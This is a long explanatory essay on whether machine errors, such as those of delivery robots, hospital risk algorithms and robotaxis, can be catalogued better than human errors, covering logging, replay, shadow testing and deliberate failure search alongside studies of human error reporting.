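# Can machine errors be catalogued better than human errors? Logging, replay, silent testing and deliberate search

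## What it takes to catalogue an error

An error catalogue lists the ways a person or a machine goes wrong, with the trigger, rate and remedy for each. A good one lets its users predict or prevent the next case. Engineers write such lists for spacecraft, and scholars have collected slips of the tongue since the nineteenth century. Driverless cars and language models (the programs behind chatbots) now make errors of their own, many of which strike people as bizarre. But a machine can keep a record of what it did, and engineers can run it again, test it where its outputs have no consequences, and search deliberately for its errors. People who think about safety disagree over whether this makes machine errors easier to catalogue than human ones. An invented event will introduce most of the terms needed to follow the disagreement.

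### A robot stops at a glass door

A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across an office lobby. Its planned route runs through a closed glass door, and there is an open doorway ten metres to the left. The robot stops a metre short of the glass and stays there until a receptionist pushes it aside.

An error is an action or output that departs from what the task or the rules required, whether or not harm follows. The robot's task was to deliver the parcel by whatever way was open, so stopping was an error, even though nobody got hurt and the glass is intact. If the building's rules had told the robot to wait for a human at every shut door, the same stop would have been correct.

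The stop is a single event, with a date and a place. A failure mode is a kind of error with a common cause or trigger, such as "halts when glass appears at close range on a route marked clear". Catalogues list failure modes, so ten thousand dated stops are only incident reports until they are grouped by cause or trigger.

The cause is a separate matter, and here it is probably the way glass transmits and reflects light. Many robots measure distance by lidar, timing the return of laser pulses. Foster, Sun and colleagues (2013) explained in *VisAGGE* why lidar often misses glass. About 92% of the light goes straight through the pane and most of the rest bounces off at the mirror angle, away from the sensor, so the lidar tends to register the pane only when the beam strikes it almost squarely. With a wall one metre behind the glass, the usable range of angles in their example was about two degrees.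 Standard mapping software treats objects as visible from every angle, so it discards the few readings of the pane as noise. In the glass-walled atrium that Foster and colleagues mapped, the standard method got 13% of the glass right.

The robot crossed the lobby at a slant, its lidar measured the wall behind the door, and its software planned a route through what looked like empty space. When the robot turned to face the door, an obstacle appeared a metre ahead. The slanted approach followed by the turn triggered the error, but the cause was the assumption in the mapping software.

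The distinction matters because a lost radio link or a jammed wheel could also have stopped the robot, and the receptionist could not have told which cause was responsible. The same assumption could also produce a different error, because a robot that never turns to face the glass may drive into it. If an engineer treated the halt as the whole problem and made the robot less likely to halt, it would break more doors.

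Engineering handbooks keep these items in separate columns. NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) defines a failure mode as the manner or observable state of a failure, and defines cause, effect, likelihood, detection and mitigation separately. Grouping errors by a shared cause or trigger is stricter than grouping them by what an observer sees, but knowing the shared trigger makes it possible to predict the next stop. Computer scientists use some of the same words differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), a standard reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, an "error" is a wrong internal state, such as the map with the missing pane. The stop would be a "failure" and the bad assumption a "fault".

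### Four requirements

A catalogue of errors has to meet four requirements to be of much use. Whether machine errors can be catalogued better than human errors depends on how well a catalogue of each can meet them.

Someone or something has to notice an error before it can be catalogued. A receptionist will notice a stopped robot that is blocking the lobby, but a robot that leaves a parcel at the wrong desk may cause no complaint for a week. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals from those it does not, and add that the detector can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by raising none when it should. People may also dispute whether a failure occurred, because a system can do exactly what its specification required and users may recognise only from the consequences that the specification was wrong. Human errors can also go unnoticed. In *The Nature and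 Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason writes that the vast majority have no consequences and that many escape the notice of both the person who made them and that person's companions, so many are never recorded.

Investigators then have to be able to find the causes. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which allows for the fact that people infer causes and may get them wrong. They also note that system failures frequently turn out on later examination to involve several faults at once. Comparing many similar events can sometimes identify a cause that is unclear from one event. Reason describes British studies of trains that passed signals at danger, in which a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. That pattern pointed to badly placed or hard-to-see signals more than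 to a careless type of driver.

Third, entries must stay valid for later cases. NASA's engineers update their analysis as designs, materials and operations change. If the robot's owner installs mapping software that keeps glass in its maps (the method of Foster and colleagues preserved 94% of it), the entry about glass doors no longer describes the robot.

Entries for human errors look more durable than entries for machine errors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) could still use a case from William James, who wrote in 1890 of absent-minded people going to the bedroom to dress for dinner, taking off one garment after another and ending up in bed. But some human errors depend on equipment, which changes. Norman also describes an experimental text editor that destroyed a writer's entire manuscript if the writer typed "edit" while the program was waiting for commands instead of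 text. That specific error disappears with the editor, but the broader error of acting on a wrong belief about which mode a device is in can still occur with other devices. Catalogues of both human and machine errors face this trade-off, since broad entries last longer but predict less.

Last, whoever keeps the catalogue needs an estimate of what it is missing. A list of forty failure modes might be nearly complete or might hold a tenth of the total. Processor makers publish lists of known design faults, called errata, and Avižienis and colleagues observe that new faults typically keep turning up for as long as the processor is in use. *Failure Mode*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, similarly notes that, for products in general, field reports reveal failure modes that engineers had rated improbable at the design stage. The quantity to estimate is the unseen share, the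 probability that the next error belongs to a failure mode not yet in the catalogue.

### Why human errors seem familiar

Human errors rarely surprise people because, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, life experience lets them guess when and where others will go wrong. Errors occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster together, and become more frequent with fatigue and distraction. Someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" to a calculus question. Institutions design safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none is left in the patient.

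Psychologists have used part of this knowledge to classify errors, starting from what the person intended. Norman defines a slip as an action other than the one the person meant to perform. For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish store drives home instead, because the two routes are almost the same and the better-practised routine takes over where they part. Reason distinguishes two other kinds of error, lapses and mistakes. In a lapse, the person forgets all or part of the intention before carrying it out. In a mistake, the person acts as planned, but the plan is wrong. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's dose has made a mistake.

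Machine errors often fit none of the three categories. The stopped robot's error is closest to what Reason calls a non-detection, a recognition failure that belongs among the slips and lapses. But Reason expects non-detections under conditions such as interruption, tiredness, hurry and not expecting a problem in that place, none of which has anything to do with laser light passing through a pane. Applying the label would not help anybody find other doors that cause the same error.

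Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and would sound equally confident either way. Their essay described the models of that time and gave no measurements to support the claim. They also acknowledged that some of the models' odd behavior is human too, since rewording a question can change a model's answer just as rewording a poll question can change the public's.

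An error can be unfamiliar to an observer without being hard to catalogue. How hard it is to catalogue depends on whether it recurs, whether it leaves traces, and whether anyone can work out what set it off. The same stop that astonished the receptionist would be dull to a technician who had already watched the robot stop at six other glass doors, and who could probably point to the door where it will stop next.

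Familiar errors can go uncatalogued for a long time. People have presumably made slips of the tongue for as long as they have talked, yet one of the first large collections that Norman cites dates from 1895. Scholars found patterns in these slips once they had large collections. The robot's error with glass, by contrast, looks absurd to a passer-by but has a very regular trigger. Foster and colleagues found that a lidar registers a given pane at the same angles as long as the background stays the same.

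A post on om.co (2026) attributes part of the current distrust of AI-written code to a lack of accumulated knowledge. It notes that commercial aviation needed decades of documented accidents to become as reliable as it is, and that industry is only in its second year of using AI-written code at scale. If this is right, time and good records will supply the missing knowledge, though they will help less with errors that never recur or that leave nothing to examine. In the meantime, people who do not know what a machine's errors look like are more likely to overlook them and leave them out of a catalogue.

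### The tools

A log is a system's record of its inputs, internal states, outputs and software version. IPG Automotive, which sells vehicle-testing software, says that logging a drive captures data including raw sensor signals, information about the surroundings and the control unit's outputs. The delivery robot's log would hold its lidar readings, the map it built from them, the planned route, the command to stop and the version number of the mapping software. An engineer could open the map and see that the pane was missing.

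Re-running the robot means executing the same software on the same recorded inputs. If the stop recurs, the engineer can narrow down the trigger by changing one input at a time until the stop disappears. But the stop may not recur. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if people can reproduce its effects and "elusive" if they can't do so systematically, and they class most of the faults that remain in large, complex software as elusive.

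Replay is broader. It means presenting a recorded situation to a system, either the one that originally encountered it or a different one. The engineer could replay Tuesday's lobby to the next version of the software, to a competitor's robot, or to a person who watches the camera footage and says which way to steer.

If the new software, given Tuesday's recording, decides to turn left towards the open doorway, an open-loop test does not carry out the turn, and the next lidar reading still comes from a robot that went straight on. The engineer learns what the software would have decided at that moment but not whether the robot would have reached the doorway. A closed-loop test uses a simulated world that reacts to the software's decisions. Law Insider's *Closed Loop Testing definition*, a compilation of legal wordings, includes one in which simulated objects respond to the system's actions.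 The simulated robot turns left, its lidar scans the lobby from the new position, and the run continues until the robot reaches the doorway or meets another problem. However, someone has to simulate the glass correctly, and Foster and colleagues warn that with smudged panes and cluttered backgrounds, the angle at which glass drops out of view is very difficult to predict.

Shadow mode, also called silent running or a silent trial, means running a system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. On a working robot, the old software stays in control while the new software logs what it would have done, and engineers review the cases where the two disagree. The inputs are real, but the test is still open-loop because the old software determines where the robot goes.

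All of these depend on situations that somebody has recorded, simulated or run into. Deliberate search means choosing test situations because they are likely to produce errors. For the robot, a program could generate thousands of simulated lobbies, varying the angle of approach, the distance to the wall behind the glass and the dirt on the pane, and favouring changes that bring the robot closer to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks, which are finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

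All of them require a rule for what counts as failure, and the Stanford AI Lab calls a complete set of realistic requirements a necessary component of safety. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that falsification searches for counterexamples and does not prove that a system is correct everywhere. Estimating the probability of failure also requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs. For the delivery robot, that means knowing how often robots in real lobbies approach glass doors from the side.

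## Three views of whether machine errors are easier to catalogue

Optimists think machine errors are easier to catalogue than human errors because engineers can log what a machine does and re-run it, which nobody can do with a person. Sceptics think the errors most worth listing are too well hidden, or too varied, for the tools to catch. Others think machines have the advantage only where somebody keeps the records, shares them and tests the systems. Few people hold strictly to one view, since the best-known optimists attach conditions and the best-known sceptics propose remedies.

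### Asking an algorithm "what if"

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, compares the work that went into two studies he helped conduct, one of employers and another, some fifteen years later, of a computer program. Both studies found racial bias, which counts as an error here because the employers' task was to pick good applicants and the program's was to pick the sickest patients.

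The study of employers, which Mullainathan ran with the economist Marianne Bertrand, used fictitious résumés. The researchers randomly gave half of them a distinctively black name, such as Jamal Jones, and the rest a white name, such as Brendan Miller. Because the names were assigned at random, a steady gap in callbacks had to come from the name. The researchers collected help-wanted advertisements and faxed off applications every day, and they set up phone numbers with voicemail to catch the replies. They worked for months before they had one data point to analyse. White names drew 50% more callbacks. In a conference talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) gave callback rates of 8.5% for white names and 6.19% for black names, which is 37% more for white names. Among résumés showing greater skill, the rates were 10.7% and 6.7%, which is 60% more.

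The study of the program, with Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli, concerned American schemes that give extra help to patients with several chronic illnesses, such as a phone line to somebody who knows their case. Places are scarce, so health systems use an algorithm to score each patient's risk and enrol those who score above a threshold. Using the scores and health records of about 200,000 people, the researchers compared black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, the black patients had about 28% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. The researchers found no such gap in medical costs.

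That second comparison showed that the error arose because the algorithm's makers had used health-care spending as a stand-in for sickness. American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. According to an estimate in Mullainathan's talk, choosing patients by health would have raised the black share of automatic enrolments from 17% to about 36%. These findings make a nearly complete catalogue entry, with a trigger, a rate and a cause.

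The researchers contacted the manufacturer on what Mullainathan calls a lark. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients and soon developed an adjusted version of the algorithm. Under the original version, black patients had some 48,000 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the adjustment cut that gap by 84%. The résumé study led to no comparable fix. It averaged results over many employers, which did not show which firm was at fault, and training people to resist implicit bias has, in Mullainathan's words, "a modest impact at best".

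Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), including Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, turned the contrast into a general argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that an investigator can prove an algorithm discriminates without reading its code, by changing one feature of an applicant, running the algorithm again and seeing whether the decision changes. They concede to sceptics that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code. This is a mathematical limit, and the only way to know is to run it. A hiring manager's answer to the same "what if" question is weak evidence, because the manager may lie, or may sincerely not know, since people construct many of their reasons after the fact.

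Investigators can also examine how somebody built the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", a program that produces the screener from past data. Whoever sets up the trainer must specify which outcome the screener should predict. An investigator who finds a gap between groups can then ask whether it comes from that choice of outcome, the data supplied, the screening rule or real differences that existed before anyone applied. In the hospital case, it came from the choice of outcome. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, centre their case on this requirement to be specific.

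An algorithm's errors can also be evidence of human ones. Amazon scrapped a hiring algorithm that was sexist, according to later news reports. Based on those reports, Mullainathan thinks its builders had trained it to predict what human recruiters would do with a résumé. If so, the algorithm reproduced the recruiters' bias in a form that anyone with access could measure, and scrapping it left those recruiters in place.

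Comparing the two studies is unfair, however, because the résumé researchers worked from outside the firms they tested, while the hospital researchers had inside access, which Mullainathan says is very rare. An employer that opened its complete hiring files would make its human recruiters easier to audit too. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single method for finding unjustified disparities in both kinds of decision. Kleinberg and colleagues also overstate the difficulty when they call experimenting with behaviour "impossible with humans". The résumé study was such an experiment, and it worked, although it was slow and could not identify a culprit.

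The hospital algorithm's error was also easy to find once somebody with access thought to look for it, because it had one cause, it affected patients in the same direction every time, and health records from the following year showed who had really been sick. Even so, health systems had applied the algorithm to roughly a hundred million people by the time the researchers published.

### One car's error and the whole fleet

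Mullainathan's second claim, that software is easier to change than people, can be extended to many machines at once. If a thousand machines run the same program, developers can use an error by one of them to improve them all.

Roboticists made this argument before robotaxis were common. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, expected better computing, data storage and communications to bring a burst of new kinds of robot that could learn from one another's experience. Google Research's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* says that robots can share experience instantly over a network, whereas a robot learning only from its own experience could take far too long to acquire a useful range of skills.

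Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a 2026 magazine article, applies the idea to driving. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus may or may not learn from the mistake, but a properly validated update can change thousands of vehicles at once. The article gives an early example from Google's self-driving project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo. In 2015 Google reported 69 events over 424,331 miles in California in which the person behind the wheel had to take over for safety. Using a simulator, Google estimated that 13 of them would otherwise have ended in contact with another object. It used the events to improve the software, whereas most human near misses leave no record to learn from.

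In *The End of Accidents* (2021), the law professor Matthew Wansley expects crashes to become engineering problems instead of regrettable accidents, but only if the law changes. He observes that the most advanced driverless cars rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid those caused by other people's errors. If a company escapes liability whenever a human was negligent, it has little reason to develop technology that would prevent those crashes. Wansley would therefore hold companies responsible for every contact their cars make, whoever was at fault. This matters for cataloguing because it would change which events a company has a motive to treat as its own errors.

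One car's error can help the others only if engineers find the right cause and their fix works in situations that differ from the recorded one. Copying software to every car also spreads bad updates as fast as good ones. A flaw in shared software can therefore appear across a whole fleet at once, while a careless driver endangers the people near one car.

People who make the fleet argument often point to crash rates, which are a separate matter from how well errors can be catalogued. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police. Someone could know this figure exactly and still not know what kind of crash will happen next. If anything, safer cars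 slow down cataloguing, because there are fewer crashes to sort.

### Hidden errors and endless situations

Missy Cummings, an engineer who spent twenty years designing and testing unmanned systems, agreed in late 2021 to become senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she disputes the popular argument that driverless cars will prevent most accidents because human drivers cause 94% of them. The NHTSA report behind that figure described the driver's error as the last event in the causal chain and warned readers not to take it for the cause.

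Cummings argues that removing the driver moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, where programmers write the code. The error stays latent until some situation brings it out, which makes it "far harder to mitigate". Unlike a tired driver, who shows signs of tiredness, a perception program with a wrong assumption shows no sign of it until the car meets a vehicle that doesn't fit the assumption.

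In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise explained that its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the lidar readings that located it correctly. The crash surprised experts, many of whom had thought it nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras. It supports Cummings's point about latent errors, since nobody outside the company seems to have foreseen the flaw. It also partly supports the optimists, because Cruise could identify the faulty estimate and the rejected readings, while most drivers could not explain their own errors in that much detail.

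Phantom braking is a better case for the sceptics. Cars from many makers brake hard for no obvious reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and Cummings wrote a year later that the cause was still unknown. The catalogue had a name for the behaviour and many incidents, but no trigger, and nobody could predict where the next one would happen. Cummings adds that a self-driving car can behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, perhaps because of the sun's position.

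But human drivers also face latent errors, such as poor lighting and bad road design, as Cummings recognizes in interpreting the 94% figure. Latent errors can still be found. Cummings wants more testing, some in simulation but most in the real world, with regulators to stop companies from cutting corners.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, worries instead that engineers could find the cause of every error they saw and still make little progress, because the next error would come from something else. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that repeatedly driving a car and fixing whatever failed might never make it acceptably safe. In slides from the same year, Koopman (2018) contrasted a world with a hundred kinds of dangerous surprise, most of which testing could find, with one containing a hundred thousand much rarer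 kinds.

The argument had grown by 2026. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in a car's training data. Some edge cases are exotic, such as a stop sign where fighter jets cross the road. Others combine ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any respectable set of training data will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they fit together, and the combinations are effectively infinite. Koopman writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found "too many edge cases to catch them all".

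Koopman concedes that people also meet edge cases. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see, and driving between the two would have dragged it along. People can cope like this with situations they haven't met before. In Koopman's view, robotaxi companies rely on that ability when they employ remote assistants to help a car that is uncertain. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in just these cases.

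How far the argument goes depends on whether one counts situations or failure modes. Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, every mistake a driverless car makes is by definition an edge case. That definition guarantees a long list, since no two situations are quite alike. But a catalogue lists failure modes, and one failure mode can cover many situations, as the delivery robot's faulty assumption about glass would in any number of lobbies. Koopman's stop-sign examples might likewise come down to one shortcoming, a failure to work out who or what controls the sign, or each might need its own fix. The infinite number of situations doesn't settle which is true, and so far neither side has an agreed way of counting.

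Koopman's stronger evidence is Waymo's trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while it is loading or unloading children. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes how Waymo's cars began passing stopped buses in Atlanta in September 2025. The company reported a fix in November and issued a recall on 10 December, but cameras recorded another violation on 12 January 2026. By then Austin's school district had counted 24 violations. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Waymo declined.

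Waymo's fleet was supposed to make errors like these easy to catalogue, since the rule is clear, the errors were on video, and one company controlled all the software and held all the logs. Waymo told NHTSA that a car could yield to a bus and then set off again because its software classified the car as being in the way. Koopman replies that in many of the videos the cars do not visibly stop or slow down. If that is right, Waymo's explanation covers only some of the errors, and a repair based on it would leave the others unfixed. Koopman suspects the problem came with a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensors to steering. This is a guess, and Waymo has not said whether it is correct. But if a major software change did cause the problem, most of Waymo's hundred million miles of earlier driving gave its engineers little information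 about the new version.

Koopman also claims that human drivers are "more trainable", but the evidence is thin. Austin had issued more than 7,000 school-bus violations to drivers in general, and about 98% of the people who got one during the first semester did not get a second. But by Koopman's rough estimate, only about 1% of the area's drivers got a violation, so a driver who had been caught once was about twice as likely to be caught again that semester as the average driver was to be caught at all. Those drivers may well pass more buses, or may be worse drivers, and some had only a few weeks left to reoffend. Nobody can tell how much the ticket changed their behavior without knowing how often they would have reoffended with no ticket.

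### What the advantage depends on

Mullainathan's case for algorithms depends on "proper regulation", which the 2019 column says the United States does not have. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the benefits arrive only if the law makes builders store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open the algorithm to examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

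This follows from how the hospital audit worked, because every step needed something that the algorithm's owner could have deleted or refused to hand over. Mullainathan points to financial markets, where firms keep and report extensive records without giving up their commercial secrets, and asks for a well-funded agency with trained auditors. Mullainathan also argues in the talk that somebody who wanted to discriminate would avoid using an algorithm if they had to store everything. Storage is cheap in most cases, though Mullainathan accepts that it becomes expensive for something like Google search, which engineers constantly retrain on enormous amounts of data.

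*A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the conditional view for driverless cars. Aleksandar Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, begins with a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over. The software did not detect her under the car, which dragged her 20 feet as it began to pull over. Cruise then filed a crash report that left out the dragging. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier that hooked onto it, and the car pushed the barrier into five parked vehicles as it tried to pull over. Bauranov finds the same pattern in NHTSA's database for the two years after the Cruise crash, where robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

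Bauranov agrees with the optimists about the tools. Driverless cars record evidence that can be replayed, and software fixes spread quickly. But aviation has also learned from errors when the evidence was much harder to recover. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and about $40 million searching the ocean floor for the wreck. They found that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. Regulators then made airline pilots everywhere train for high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the sensors on two of its models, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions. Part of the error was human, and the industry still catalogued it and acted on it. The institution seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of error.

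Bauranov would give NHTSA similar powers. The agency would keep a common classification of incidents and collect reports of near misses and sensor failures as well as crashes. If one operator's car behaved dangerously, NHTSA could order every other operator to test for the same behaviour and show that its own fleet was free of it. The orders would describe the vehicle's behaviour and let each company decide how to address it in software.

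Classifying errors by behaviour can put errors with different causes in the same category, so a fix for one may do nothing for another. "Keeps moving after contact", for example, covers both the Cruise car, whose software failed to detect the woman, and the Waymo car with a barrier caught on it, which may have had different causes. Still, a rival company that knows only the behaviour can test for it, which is much more useful than reading about the incident in the news.

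Sharing logs between companies would not be enough either. Bauranov reports that Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States, so one company already has most of the country's robotaxi experience. The school-bus errors still recurred within that company. To prevent them, Waymo needed a fix that worked and a test that could show whether it did, rather than a rival's logs. The conditional view therefore has to include testing as well as records.

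This view combines points from both sides. It includes the optimists' claims that an investigator with access can examine a machine more precisely than a person, and that a good repair can reach every copy. It also includes Cummings's point that errors stay hidden until someone tests for them, and Koopman's point that a company's word is poor evidence of a repair. Almost no one in the debate rejects the conditions outright. Even Skeptic's enthusiastic article calls for independent audits and public reports that include software versions. The president of IIHS, announcing the low crash rates, said the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

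Such wide agreement is a little suspicious, because a defender of the conditional view can always explain a disappointing catalogue by saying that the records were not complete enough or the tests not independent enough. To make a definite claim, defenders have to predict that errors will repeat less where the conditions hold. Bauranov's slogan for the industry, "zero repeats", at least refers to something that people could count.

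### Where the views part

Evidence could settle most of what remains in dispute, or at least narrow it.

- How good is the human baseline? Mullainathan sets machines against hiring managers, who leave almost no usable record. Bauranov sets them against aviation, where pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence since 1976. Machine errors may look easy to catalogue beside the first and badly neglected beside the second.
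- Do logs explain errors, or only show that they happened? Optimists need the record to lead to a cause, as the hospital data did. If it usually stops at a description of the behaviour, as with phantom braking, much of the advantage goes.
- Does an error come back when engineers re-run the machine on the same inputs? The "what if" method assumes that it does. If the output changes from run to run anyway, then a changed output after a changed name proves nothing until somebody has repeated the test many times.
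- Do tests predict what happens in use? A company can check an update only against recorded or simulated situations before release, and the fleet argument needs those checks to carry over to the street.
- Does deliberate search find the errors that matter? The hospital researchers knew that they were looking for a racial gap. It is less clear how anyone would look for an error that nobody has thought of, or how to tell the serious ones from the merely odd.
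- How much stays unseen? On Koopman's account, even excellent records of past errors would say little about the next one. Optimists need new errors to fall mostly under headings already in the catalogue.

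## How well human errors are recorded and repeated

Researchers have logged, replayed and deliberately searched for human errors to some degree, although the case for machines rests partly on the idea that nobody can. The résumé study was a deliberate search for employers' errors. Other researchers have filmed thousands of drivers, transcribed pilots' conversations and given fingerprint examiners the same prints twice without telling them. These records have gaps, and the hardest to fill is what the person was thinking.

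### Crashes that leave no record

American drivers had about 14.2 million crashes in 2019, and 53.2% of them never reached police files, according to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). The share was 59.7% for crashes that damaged only property, 31.9% for crashes that injured somebody, and zero for fatal crashes. The National Academies point out that some drivers settle privately. Even when a driver calls the police, they may not file a report, because most states set a minimum amount of damage for one, from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont.

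The estimate is rough. The rates derive from interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. From those interviews alone, NHTSA calculated that about 30% of crashes went unreported, while a 1981 survey had given 47%. Blincoe and colleagues use a higher figure largely because insurers' records showed many more damaged vehicles than the police data or the interviews did.

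Police reports can also lack detail. A driver fled the scene in 15% of the crashes that police recorded in 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Foundation Reports Hit-and-Run Crashes Reach Record Levels* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* counts 6.1 million police-recorded crashes that year, so in about 920,000 of them at least one driver did not stay to explain what had happened.

### Why people are poor witnesses to their own errors

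When the driver does stay, an investigator can ask what went wrong. The answer's usefulness depends on whether people know the causes of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they often don't. Much of the paper reviews other psychologists' experiments, and one of the clearest is from 1931.

The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory that also contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. He asked each participant to tie the ends of the two cords together, but the cords hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Participants easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find another. Most people could not find the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging.

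After a participant had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered about the room. The participant typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds, and Maier immediately asked where the idea had come from. One participant said, "It just dawned on me." Another, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

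That third may not have remembered the hint's effect either. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. Some participants saw the decoy before the real hint, and all of them said the decoy had helped and denied that the real hint had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they did something, they usually infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

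Some psychologists criticised the statistics in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, and others argued that people give much better evidence when they report their thoughts while working on a problem than when they explain themselves afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, so a driver who blames low sun may well be correct. But self-reports are least reliable for causes that nobody would suspect, and those are the most important ones to add to a catalogue. Maier's participants were also explaining a success, whereas a driver explaining a crash has to think about how the police and an insurer will respond.

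### Cameras in the car

Continuous recording avoids some of these problems. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers in the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded volunteers driving their own cars in six parts of the United States. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, count approximately 3,400 drivers and 5.5 million trips. Four cameras filmed the driver's face and hands and the road in front and behind, while other equipment logged speed, braking and accelerator position. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports about 35 million miles of driving and more than a million hours of video.

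Nobody could watch all of that, so the researchers ran a dozen algorithms over the trips to look for signs of trouble, such as a sudden swerve or braking harder than 0.65 g (about two-thirds of the acceleration of a falling object). Staff then checked the flagged moments on video and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. For each one, they coded 75 variables describing the driver, the road and the sequence of events. A later paper, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Researchers may have found the additional events by searching the same recordings further, which would be hard to do with police files.

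The algorithms mostly find errors that end in a sudden movement, such as hard braking or a swerve. A driver who rolls through a stop sign on an empty street does neither, so the error is likely to go unflagged unless a staff member happens to be watching that clip for another reason.

The cameras recorded drowsiness before crashes far more often than police reports do. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, researchers checked whether the driver's eyes were open in each frame of the last three minutes of video before each SHRP 2 crash. They classed a driver as drowsy if the eyes were closed in at least 12% of the frames. They found that 9.5% of drivers were drowsy before they crashed, and 10.8% before crashes serious enough to report to the police. Official statistics, which rely on police reports, gave 1.4%. The samples differ, since SHRP 2 used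 volunteers and deliberately included extra young and old drivers, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Drowsiness is hard for police to detect because they have no equivalent of a breathalyser for it, a crash wakes people up, and drowsy drivers may not have realised they were drowsy.

The researchers still had to leave out 23% of the crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes. Eyelids also show only one kind of inattention. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about an argument at work looks much like one who is paying attention.

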